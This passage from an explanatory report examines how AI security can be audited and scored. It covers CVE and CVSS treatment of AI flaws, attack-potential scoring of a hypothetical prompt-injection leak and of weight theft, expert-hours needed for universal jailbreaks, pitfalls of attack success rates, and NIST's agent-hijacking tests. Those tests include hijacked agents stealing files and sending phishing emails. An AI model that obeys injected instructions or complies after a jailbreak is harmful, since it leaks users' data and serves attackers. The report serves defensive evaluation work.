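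### Whether software auditing carries over to models

Official bodies mostly treat AI security as part of ordinary cybersecurity. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2020), from the European standards organisation ETSI, describes the problem in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability at each stage of the machine learning life cycle. It places bias, ethics and explainability among the "broader challenges".

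In November 2024, Spring and Bawa, two officials of the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), made the case more explicitly in *AI Red Teaming*. They class red teaming as part of AI testing, and AI testing as part of the software testing that engineers have practised for more than four decades. They agree that AI needs new tools and benchmarks, but see no difference big enough to justify "a drastically different approach". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had reached a more tentative position after a workshop with Stanford University in July 2022, where most participants recommended that practitioners experiment with extending existing cybersecurity processes to AI. Spring also co-wrote the workshop's report, so the two sources are not independent.

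The opposing argument starts from the definition of an audit as a comparison of a product's behaviour with a specification. Nobody can completely specify what a model should do. When a model fails, no auditor can trace the failure to a line of code, and nobody can confirm that retraining has fixed it. Behaviour is also statistical, so one failure proves little. On this argument, a software auditor assessing a model would have no standard to judge it by and no way to close a finding.

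Practising auditors support the claim about audits. Trail of Bits' *ToB NTIA Comments*, a security company's submission to an American government agency, concedes that without legal standards, accountability practices can meaningfully assess only claims that developers have already specified. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, published by the same company, explains that such claims are hard to derive for a model because its design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. The assistant's developers can describe the training process exactly and still be unable to write down the right response to every possible email.

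Like trained models, ordinary software is rarely fully specified, but security specialists test it all the time. They only need to know what must not happen. A penetration tester who gets hold of the payroll file, for example, knows without a specification that the test has succeeded. Spring and Bawa also cite Rice's theorem, a computer science result that no general procedure can decide a non-trivial property of every program's behaviour. But engineers can still prove properties of particular programs, and often do, so the theorem is less helpful than it looks.

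Developers can also specify narrow properties of a model. For an image classifier *f* and a picture *x*, one is that *f*(*x* + *d*) = *f*(*x*) for every change *d* that alters no pixel by more than a small amount ε. Bieringer and colleagues regard mathematical verification of this kind as reliable on smaller models, though it covers only the pictures checked and changes of up to ε per pixel. For the email assistant, a useful property would be that no document leaves the company without approval. An evaluator could check this in the code that sends messages, without knowing how the model works. Selected claims about a model can therefore be audited even when the lack of a complete specification rules out a complete audit.

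The point about tracing failures is stronger. According to Bieringer and colleagues, a model's vulnerability may come from bad data, reused weights or code that affected the training, and it may be impossible to prove which. Spring and Bawa offer a counterexample from conventional software, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, whose flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s. One of its errors was a race condition, in which operations run in the wrong order. Such errors are hard to reproduce, and it can be hard to tell which lines of code need changing. Tracing can therefore be very difficult in software too, but the Therac-25 had a design error that engineers could find. A model's vulnerability may come from many small influences across millions of documents, with no single mistake to correct.

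*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) observes that a system that keeps learning may need continuous reassessment, which complicates conventional patch management. Software vendors also ship bad patches, and the CVE rules provide for the insecurity that an incomplete fix leaves behind. A model developer can repeat the same attacks before and after retraining, much as a software tester does. But a programmer who has corrected a faulty length check can explain why no input of that kind will work again, whereas the model developer knows only that these particular attacks now fail, and a reworded version might still succeed. Some repairs, such as removing an assistant's permission to send mail, avoid this problem because they leave the model unchanged.

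The statistical premise is the weakest part of the argument. Spring and Bawa reply that conventional software is unpredictable too, and cite a 2021 flaw in the NGINX web server, where changing one or a few bytes of network input could give an attacker total control. A better reply is that one failure can be enough to show that a system is insecure. If the policy is that confidential documents never leave the company, a single leak violates it. Attackers can also try repeatedly. At two leaks per thousand independent attempts, 350 attempts give them about an even chance of success. Finding no failures shows much less, and penetration testers have always had that problem.

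Auditors of trained models can still use software security's practice of stating claims, attacking them and recording what happened. But they cannot rely on reading the code, as they would with conventional software, to predict behaviour or to confirm that a repair covers every variant of an attack. Khlaaf wrote in 2023 that static analysis, formal verification and comprehensive testing did not transfer to models and that equivalents were missing or unfinished. Spring and Bawa are mostly concerned with keeping AI testing inside existing institutions, which is compatible with this conclusion.

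### Khlaaf's case for defining the conditions of use first

If an audit can cover only selected claims, someone has to choose which ones. Khlaaf proposes starting with the operational design domain, a concept from automated driving that describes the conditions under which a system is designed to work properly. A self-driving car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, so an assessment would mean little if it didn't specify the road and the weather.

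Khlaaf argues that most AI assessments examine general properties without limiting their scope to a particular use. This makes assessing a general-purpose model unmanageable, because each application has its own risks. Aviation authorities approve a particular design against particular airworthiness requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general. Khlaaf likewise proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model. The assessor would describe the application, the people involved, the routes that inputs and outputs take, the legally protected groups that might be harmed, and the assets at stake. Within that scope, the assessor would identify hazards and rate each by multiplying its probability by its severity.

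The proposal is mainly about safety, in Khlaaf's sense of protecting the surroundings from the system, but the same description would help a security assessor because it determines which policies matter. In an example from Bieringer and colleagues, an attack that makes a vision system confuse red with green is far more serious in an autonomous vehicle than at a supermarket checkout that sorts apples. A test of the vision model alone could show how often the attack works, but not whether that rate is acceptable.

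Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), at the German Aerospace Center, call drawing up the description "extremely challenging" for complex systems in the real world and report that the result is often incomplete. Security adds a further problem because an attacker, unlike snow on a car's route, may deliberately create a situation that the developer excluded. For the email assistant, "the user's ordinary business correspondence" would be a poor limit, since the danger lies in mail that is not ordinary. An assessor would have to include hostile input in the conditions of use. Otherwise the vendor could define those conditions to exclude the attack, much as Huawei's assumptions for MindSpore removed poisoned data from the evaluation.

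### How CVE numbers and severity scores work

Researchers who find a flaw normally report it to a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that the CVE Program has authorised to assign CVE numbers. For many products this is the vendor, which gets the first chance to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or fails to answer within 72 hours, a higher body in the program decides. An assigner who cannot reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort should assign a number anyway, so that people can discuss the issue.

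The number names a flaw without ranking it. Severity comes from a separate method, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1 the scorer answers eight questions: how the attacker reaches the product, how complex the attack is, what access rights it needs, whether a user has to take part, whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, and how badly confidentiality, integrity and availability suffer. Each answer stands for a fixed value. If the damage stays within the component, the formula is:

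- impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]
- exploitability = 8.22 × route × complexity × rights × user involvement
- score = impact + exploitability, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

The email assistant's leak scores 7.5, which counts as "high". A serious loss of confidentiality counts as 0.56 and the other two losses as 0, so the impact is 3.60. The attack works over the network (0.85), has low complexity (0.77), needs no rights (0.85) and needs no action by a user (0.85), so its exploitability is 3.89.

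Two of these answers are debatable. The attack may not count as low complexity if it works only twice in a thousand attempts, and an employee who asks for a summary of the inbox is arguably a user taking part. Depending on the answers, the score is 7.5, 6.5, 5.9 or 5.3, and the last three count only as "medium". None of the questions covers the attack success rate, and version 4.0, published in 2023, replaced the formula without adding one that does. Khlaaf cites literature that finds security scoring methods subjective in general, and notes that CVSS measures individual vulnerabilities and does not model threats to a whole design.

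The scorer's judgement has recently become more important. Analysts at NIST, which runs the American National Vulnerability Database, used to add their own scores. Since April 2026, they no longer do so routinely if the organisation that assigned the vulnerability's number has already supplied a score (SiliconANGLE, 2026). They will still intervene if a score does not seem to match the vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*. If an AI company assigns its own numbers, its answers to the debatable questions will therefore usually stand.

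### Where flaws in AI fit badly

As of September 2022, Musser, Lohn and colleagues knew of only one CVE record in the national database that concerned a model (*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, 2023). It described how an attacker could copy the model behind Proofpoint's spam filter and use the copy to get messages past the original.

The CVE Program has been trying to settle the matter since. Its working group on AI surveyed members about which cases should get a CVE number, and in January 2025 the CVE Program (2025) recorded "surprisingly mixed results". By October the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release products with AI. The group held that most issues arise in applications and not in models, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), which is close to NVIDIA's view. It also wanted to clarify when prompt injection and flaws in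 the code that loads model files should get numbers.

The current rules forbid assigners to decide solely on the type of technology, so they may not reject a report merely because it concerns AI. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) already contained this provision, but the rule on evading detection has since changed. In 2024, evading detection did not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern and failed. Under the 2026 wording, getting past "inherently imperfect" detection does not normally count unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Many AI safeguards, including the email assistant's filter, are imperfect detectors, so an attacker who gets a request past one has usually not found a vulnerability that qualifies for a CVE. A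 report like the Proofpoint one might now have to identify a specific flaw in how the filter was built.

Guidance on default settings is now more detailed, which may help people who report flaws in agents. Assigners should treat an insecure default as a vulnerability if the behaviour it causes is surprising or poorly documented. A default that lets an assistant send mail on its own might qualify, though the model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions would not.

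Companies can draw the line more narrowly. Under a policy published in November 2025, OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers to important, exploitable flaws in software that it distributes, but generally not to problems on its own servers. The policy excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), hallucinations and policy bypasses, for which OpenAI directs people to other channels. Leaving out servers makes practical sense because customers cannot install updates there. But most customers use such models as a hosted service, so the CVE register will contain little about the part of the system they depend on most. An assessor who finds no entry for a hosted model therefore learns almost nothing about its security.

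*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for disclosing vulnerabilities. It reported that prompt injection was in scope at 71% of vendors, adversarial examples at 80% and model extraction at 90%. These three percentages must refer to a smaller group than the 264, since more than a third of the 264 had no channel. The vendors still appear more willing to accept reports about theft of their models than about manipulation of their customers' assistants.

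In 2026 the CVE Program has given much of its attention to using AI to find flaws. More than 700 people registered for a July forum on the subject, where the program heard about duplicate reports, false positives and overworked maintainers of open-source software (CVE Program, 2026). The program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws their systems discover in other products. Neither the forum nor the pilot deals much with flaws in the AI models themselves.

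### Reporting attacks instead of weaknesses

Bieringer and colleagues, who include staff from Microsoft, IBM, Qualcomm and the German Federal Office for Information Security, think AI needs a different kind of report. In a 2025 version of their work, they list seven differences from conventional security. The most important is that virtually all models share the same known weaknesses, so another report that a model is susceptible to adversarial examples adds little. Knowing which weaknesses attackers actually exploit, and how, would be more useful.

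Models also differ from ordinary software in ways that affect vulnerability reporting. An attack on a model may consist of a single query, so there could be far more incidents than a procedure designed for occasional software bugs can handle. The usual waiting period before publication gives the vendor time to prepare a fix, so it is much less useful if no fix exists. The model and its data may be trade secrets, which makes it hard to let outsiders reproduce the problem. People who report a stolen model may not distinguish between copying the model file and training an imitation on the model's answers, though the two call for different defences.

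The group proposes that organisations collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, called disclosure datasets, instead of publishing attacks one at a time. Developers could use each batch to harden their next models, and they would have time to restrict access or add other protections before its release. This spreads the cost, but attackers can also use a published batch as long as the underlying weakness remains. A company could protect its trade secrets by demonstrating the cause of an incident on a public model. The group admits that this works only if the company has found the real cause, which may be impossible.

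An independent and regularly audited organisation would receive the reports, check that a demonstration on a substitute model was faithful, and publish sensitive information only in aggregate. The reports would be machine-readable, because people could not read them all. They would include the exact model version, its intended and actual use, its existing protections and the origin of its components.

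The 2026 version turns these ideas into a reporting scheme, based partly on calls with twelve experts. It records vulnerabilities and incidents as separate, linked entries, since one vulnerability can lead to many incidents and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities. In the group's tests, different people consistently identified similar topics in the same incidents, but automatic tagging with a language model such as ChatGPT was of limited use, which is a problem for a scheme meant to handle large numbers of reports. ETSI has adopted the scheme as the basis for a reporting standard.

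The scheme does not yet fully cover agents, and in early 2026 the group was collecting advice from another 20 experts on how to adapt it. An agent can cause harm because of the situation it has reached, even when no single input is malicious. If the email assistant forwarded a document after a week of reading messages from several people, a report containing only the last message might not be enough to reproduce the leak.

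## How strong an attacker the system must withstand

The email assistant might resist a stranger who tries a few tricks copied from the internet and still leak documents to a specialist who works on it for a month. Whether it is "secure" depends on which attacker the company has in mind. ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security; Part 3* (2025) makes a similar point about security tests in general, most of which have no definite result until the tester knows who the attacker is and where the product will be used. The European grades of assurance already specify an attacker, with "substantial" covering attackers with limited skills and resources and "high" covering those with significant ones.

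### How evaluators score an attack

Evaluators express the required strength as a number, the attack potential. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) tells them to add up points for five factors:

- Elapsed time is the time it takes to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out.
- Expertise is general skill. A proficient person knows how this type of product behaves, while an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and how to devise new attacks.
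- Knowledge of the target ranges from public information to "critical" details that only a few individuals have.
- Window of opportunity is how long the attacker needs access to the product, or how many copies of it.
- Equipment ranges from an ordinary computer to bespoke tools that are specially made, very expensive or restricted in distribution.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A day or less 0, up to a week 1, up to a fortnight 2, up to a month 4; each further month adds 3 until the fourth (13), then 2 until the sixth (17); anything longer 19 |
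| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or not needed 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke types 9 |

The evaluators list possible attacks, estimate a score for each, and run penetration tests where an estimate needs confirmation. The lowest-scoring successful attack determines which of the five vulnerability analysis levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, the product can pass.

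| Lowest score of a successful attack | Attack potential needed | Highest level the product can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | AVA_VAN.5 |

The Qualcomm processor, which claimed AVA_VAN.5, would have failed if the laboratory had broken it with an attack rated at 21 points. Attackers' motivation adds no points, though it may influence which level a vendor aims for.

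Common Criteria states that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. It also notes that one vulnerability can make another easier to exploit, so a product with several flaws may be weaker than their separate scores suggest.

### A prompt attack and a theft of weights

Suppose a proficient attacker finds within a day an email that makes the assistant forward a confidential document. The attacker uses public knowledge and an ordinary computer, and anyone can email the assistant. Now suppose a well-funded team steals the model's weights from inside a data centre. The operation takes eight months and requires specialists in chips and networks, design details that the operator shares only with certain staff, and over a month inside the data centre. The team also builds its own equipment.

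| Factor | Prompt attack | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 19 |
| Expertise | 3 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 10 |
| Equipment | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 3 | 51 |

The prompt attack scores only 3 points, so the assistant fails at every level. If the same attack took an expert two months, it would score 13 and the assistant could pass AVA_VAN.2. To pass AVA_VAN.5, the attack would have to score 25. A prompt attack gets no points for inside knowledge, access or equipment, so all 25 would have to come from time and expertise, which means the attack would have to take a single expert more than six months.

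The theft scores so high that the system could pass AVA_VAN.5 even though the attack works. Evaluators would call the weakness a residual vulnerability, meaning a known weakness that the assumed attacker cannot exploit. Because the top band starts at 25, the highest level gives little assurance to an owner worried about foreign intelligence services.

There may also be an easier route to the weights. A proficient technician who already works in the data centre might need a week, easy access, sensitive knowledge and an ordinary disk, which adds up to 12 points. A security target that assumes trustworthy staff would exclude this attack from the evaluation.

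Evaluators can also score attacks that depend on luck by converting the odds into time. In an example from Common Criteria, a terminal accepts four-digit pass numbers, with 5,026 allowed combinations, and limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour. An average attack needs 2,513 guesses, or about 42 hours, and scores one point. The email assistant attack needs roughly 350 messages for an even chance of success, and it scores no points for time if the attacker sends them all in one day. A limit of one message per day would stretch the attack to almost a year and raise its time score to 19, unless the attacker used more addresses.

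### Finding an attack and repeating it

The general method gives one score for the whole attack, including its discovery. Smart card evaluators score discovering an attack and repeating it separately, then add the scores. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains that card issuers need to know what an attack would require once a script for it is on the internet. The score for repetition therefore assumes a second attacker who has the first one's instructions.

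This makes a large difference for prompts. An attack prompt that takes an expert more than six months to find scores 25 under the general method, which is high enough for the product to pass AVA_VAN.5. In the smart card table, finding the prompt scores 6 points for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for standard equipment. Repeating the attack adds only 2, for the equipment, because anybody can paste the finished text within minutes. The total is 14, and a card that fell to an attack scoring less than 16 would get no rating.

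ENISA chose these points for cards, so the 14 is not a valid score for a model. But the reason for the gap also applies to models. A thief who wants to repeat a laboratory attack on another card usually has to do some of the physical work again, whereas a prompt can be copied without further work. An assessment of a model should therefore report both figures.

As ENISA acknowledges, assuming that attackers share their methods is a worst case, since rival criminals may keep them secret. The provider of a hosted model can also block a prompt once it becomes known, which makes the attack hard to repeat until someone finds a variant. But the provider cannot take back stolen weights, and a thief can simply pass them on. Smart card evaluators normally award no points for repetition when an attacker extracts a master key that all cards share, because the attacker can pass on the key in the same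 way.

### Attacks that carry over to other products

An attack technique developed on one model may also work on others, so evaluators of the next model must decide whether to count the months spent inventing it. For smart cards, evaluators count the development effort until a date set by the certification body and agreed across the European scheme. After that date, they score only the work still needed to apply the technique. An AI scheme could adopt this rule, but it would need somebody with the authority to set the date.

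ENISA also considers "sibling products", products on the market that resemble the one under test but have fewer protections. An attacker can practise on the sibling before attacking the better-protected product. For a hosted model, the sibling might be an older version or a related model whose weights anyone can download.

The rule matters because card evaluators sometimes receive special samples with certain protections switched off, which help them find weak spots faster. They then estimate two scores, and in most cases the lower one counts. The first assumes an attacker without such a sample. The second uses the effort actually spent, plus up to 9 points for how hard the sample would be to obtain. If a related product on open sale would serve the same purpose, the extra points fall to 0, or to 2 if the public does not know that it can replace the sample.

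An AI developer could likewise let evaluators attack the email assistant's model without its filter. The extra points would be justified only if outsiders had no similar model to practise on.

### When AI does the attacker's work

Scores also go out of date. ETSI warns developers that attacks become easier as people refine and distribute them, so a system that once resisted attackers with high potential may later resist only those with basic potential. AI can speed this up by reducing the time and expertise attackers need. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the length of hacking tasks models can complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months.

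Suppose breaking into the assistant's serving software takes an expert three months with specialised tools. The attack scores 20, and the software can pass AVA_VAN.4. If an AI model later lets a proficient person do the same within a week, the score drops to 8 and the unchanged software fails at every level.

eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported OpenAI's assessment that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI has restricted these abilities with safeguards, so an attacker may have to defeat one AI system's safeguards before using it to attack another. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo also expects AI to strengthen attackers with few resources.

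It is also unclear which factor should cover the attacker's AI model. If the model counts as equipment, the score depends on who can get it. ENISA generally classes tools costing up to €10,000 as standard, up to €200,000 as specialised and above that as bespoke, and lists even a high-end GPU card as standard. A subscription to a public model would therefore add no points. But equipment can also be bespoke because its distribution is restricted. The Decoder reported in spring 2026 that Anthropic was limiting its Claude Mythos model to a small group. An attack that needed such a model could score 7 points for equipment, but 0 once the model was publicly released. Evaluators would have to state which AI tools they assumed were available, and on what date.

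### RAND's security levels

Attack potential describes what it takes to break a product. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), starts instead from the attacker's resources. It sorts hacking operations into five classes and defines a security level for each, SL1 to SL5, as the protection an organisation needs against that class. SL1 is meant to protect against amateurs, SL3 against criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL5 against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. SL2 and SL4 cover attackers in between.

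To work out what each level requires, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and staff of leading AI companies. It compiled 38 ways to steal weights or aid a theft, from attacking outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker against an average technology company. RAND generally assigned a protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it blocks. Eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. RAND adjusted the levels in further rounds of consultation.

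These levels distinguish between strong attackers that the Common Criteria groups in its top band. They also show a problem with scoring attacks by the resources they require. According to RAND, states develop attack tools in advance and reuse them, so one more operation costs far less than their total investment. The 19 points for the eight-month theft may include work that a state finished years ago for another target. Some tools are cheap for any attacker. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

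A security level (SL) rating depends mainly on which measures an organisation has in place. The levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed more about strong attackers than about weak ones. Most considered the feasibility of AI-specific attacks highly uncertain.

The levels also cover only the theft of weights. RAND left out poisoning and most prompt injection, so a company could reach SL5 and still sell an email assistant vulnerable to a 3-point attack. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applies the approach to the know-how behind models and lists 44 ways to steal it. Know-how is harder to contain than weights because an employee can reveal some of it in a brief conversation.

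### Expert-hours as a measure of resistance

For attacks on models themselves, the best public figures on the effort required come from the UK AI Security Institute. Its experts search for a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to comply with a wide range of harmful requests, and record how long the search takes. The institute's December 2025 report compares two leading models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute's staff, gives figures for different types of request. The Decoder reported the institute's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which dates from April 2026.

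| Source | Safeguards that the experts defeated | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Earlier model, requests about biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Model released six months later, same type of request | Over 7 hours |
| Davies | Requests about biological misuse | 5 hours |
| Davies | Other harmful requests | 10 minutes |
| The Decoder | GPT-5.5, requests for help with cyberattacks | 6 hours |

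The time needed for a successful attack rose roughly fortyfold, from 10 minutes to over 7 hours, but the scores under the general method would differ little. Both times earn 0 points because they are under a day. A proficient person could perhaps have carried out the 10-minute attack, which reused a publicly known weakness, while the later one had to be new and arguably required an expert. The scores would then be 3 and 6, and both models would fail at every level. Either the scale is too coarse for models, or no tested safeguard comes near the resistance expected of even modestly certified products, or both.

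The hours are also hard to compare. They depend on the skill of one team, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer. They measure the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, whereas someone attacking the email assistant needs only one leaked document. They also may not apply to the product now on sale. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the GPT-5.5 test, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. OpenAI has since strengthened the safeguards again for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. A useful report of expert-hours would therefore name the exact configuration, describe the team and give the date.

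### How smart card evaluators keep their scores consistent

Two laboratories could easily disagree about whether an attack needs a proficient person or an expert, and a difference of three points can decide whether a product gets a certificate. For smart cards, ENISA reduces the scope for disagreement by defining these levels in detail. A proficient attacker can follow an available procedure and adjust its settings as described, while an expert can devise new attacks or adapt complex ones to a new target. Ratings must reflect the difficulty for an outsider, even if the laboratory already has the necessary tools from earlier work.

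Evaluators also share a catalogue of nine groups of attacks, including physical ones such as disturbing a chip with light or reading its secrets from its power consumption. Chip makers, card vendors, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers compile it and revise it as attacks improve. A laboratory must consider every group and choose the relevant attacks in agreement with the certification body. ENISA encourages but does not require laboratories and manufacturers to search for new attacks. The public version of the catalogue only outlines the attacks, but certification bodies can provide more detail and examples of scored attacks.

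The guidance suggests spending about three person-months testing a new chip at AVA_VAN.5. If an attack would take longer than the evaluators have, they may estimate the remaining time from their measurements. The developer can challenge the resulting score, and if the developer and evaluators cannot agree, the certification body decides.

AI evaluators have NIST's taxonomy of attacks, but it does not rate how much effort each attack takes. They have no comparable set of scored examples, no common definition of an expert in attacking models, and no rule for scoring an attacker's AI tools. No organization is responsible for deciding when a new technique counts as common knowledge.

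A catalogue for AI would also need faster updates than ENISA's document, which went through four versions between October 2022 and February 2025, some with only minor changes. In February 2026, two months after publishing its expert-hours figures, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This technique may have made scores based on how long human experts take to find such attacks outdated.

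## Measuring a model's resistance by attacking it

AI developers usually publish an attack success rate rather than expert-hours. This rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve a defined goal under stated conditions. The email assistant leaked data in two of every thousand attempts, so its rate is 0.2%. That figure means little unless the testers explain how they chose the hostile emails and what they counted as a leak.

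### What a rate depends on

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as a poll estimates the views of a whole population. To define that probability, testers have to specify what counts as success, which attack goals they are sampling from, the conditions under which the attacker works, and how they combine single attempts into one figure. For the email assistant, they have to specify six items.

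| Item | Example for the email assistant | Effect on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A confidential document leaves the company | Counting any unwanted email as a success would raise it |
| Judge of success | A program that searches outgoing mail for marked documents | A program that overlooks paraphrased documents lowers it |
| Set of tasks | Summaries, replies and bookings, in the proportions staff use them | Leaving out the tasks that are hardest to defend lowers it |
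| Attempts allowed | One email per document, or up to 100 | More attempts raise it |
| Attacker's knowledge | The company's address, but not the assistant's instructions | More knowledge usually raises it |
| Configuration | Exact weights, instructions, filter and tools | Switching off the filter usually raises it |

The name "attack success rate" can mislead because many studies report the share of harmful requests for which at least one of several attacks worked, not the share of all attacks that worked. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define their rates ambiguously and omit the calculation from their published code, so readers cannot always tell which rate a study reports.

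### Why two rates are often not comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues show that studies of jailbreaks compare success rates that were measured in different ways. One study reported that its new method succeeded for 89% of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, against 31% for a rival method. The researchers collected 392 answers to each request with the new method and judged the most promising one, but they judged only a single answer with the rival method. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 answers, so the two percentages do not show which method is better.

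The group then repeated part of the study and found that the success rate for single answers stayed near 20% under almost all settings of the model. When it drew 49 answers per request and counted the request as a success if any answer succeeded, the rate rose under settings that made the answers more varied. In another test, the group sent 160 requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any jailbreak, and got at least one success for 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model. The judges differed, so these figures are not strictly comparable either, but much of the success that seemed to come from the attack method may have come from the number of tries.

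The requests can also distort an attack's success rate, because a model that answers an acceptable question has not failed a security test. The 160 "harmful" requests came from that earlier study, which had reported a success rate of over 80% for political requests to two OpenAI models. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten political requests, they found that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable.

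Errors by the judge are harder to notice. Testers often use a language model to decide which attacks succeeded, because people could not read hundreds of thousands of answers. If *a* is the true success rate, the rate that testers can expect to measure is:

measured rate = *a* × (share of real successes the judge recognises) + (1 − *a*) × (share of failures the judge mistakes for successes)

In the group's example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. Such differences occur in practice. An earlier study found that automated judges often misjudged a safe style of answer from the model Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely did so with other models.

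False alarms matter most when the true rate is low. Suppose the email assistant leaks in 0.2% of attempts, and the judge flags 95% of the leaks but also 1% of harmless outcomes. The measured rate would be about 1.2%, six times the true one. Testers can avoid this by having a person check every reported success, though that does not find the leaks the judge missed.

### Repeated attempts and perfect scores

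If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the others, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%.

The same reasoning limits what testers can conclude from a perfect score. If the true attack success rate were 1%, they would still have a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing no successes in 300 independent attempts. At the usual 95% confidence level, they can rule out only rates that would produce no successes less than 5% of the time, so 300 failed attacks still allow a true rate of nearly 1%. When no attempt succeeds, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of attempts.

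| True rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 100 attempts | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts | Failed attempts needed to rule this rate out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Almost 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 63% | Almost 100% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 18% | 86% | 1,497 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | About 30,000 |

These calculations assume that every task is equally hard to attack, which is rarely true. Suppose the average success rate over 100 tasks is 1%. If the rate is 1% for each task, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at every task should succeed at about 63 of them. But if the attack always works on one task and never on the other 99, the attacker will succeed at only one, however many attempts they make. The single-attempt average is the same in both cases, so testers have to repeat the attacks to find out how much repetition helps the attacker.

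### NIST's agent-hijacking evaluation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, ran such an experiment on agents. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of "agent hijacking", a form of indirect prompt injection. The agents used an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in October 2024, that was among the models most resistant to such attacks at the time.

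CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent works on a legitimate task and comes across data containing an attack. The attack counts as successful if the agent completes the attacker's task. CAISI's staff spent several days improving the framework, including by fixing bugs in the scenarios. They also added more serious goals, such as running a program from an untrusted source, stealing all of a user's cloud files and sending personalised phishing emails.

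CAISI measured the effect of repeated attempts on five attack tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one success in 25 would be practically certain, so some tasks must have been much harder than the average suggests. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, partly because the harm differs so much. Getting an agent to run a malicious script often worked and could open the way to many further attacks. Mass data theft worked less often but would be far more damaging than a harmless email.

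Specialists from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this particular model using a random selection of the office tasks. They then tested the attacks on office tasks they had set aside, to check that the attacks worked beyond the tasks used to develop them. The experiment's most important result was that the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest previously known attack. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they were not designed for.

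A laboratory that tried only the known attacks would have reported an attack success rate about a seventh of what a determined attacker could achieve. The model dates from 2024, so neither figure applies to current products. But the experiment shows that testing with a fixed set of attacks can greatly understate a model's vulnerability, even when the model compares well with its competitors.

### Why a test shows only a minimum

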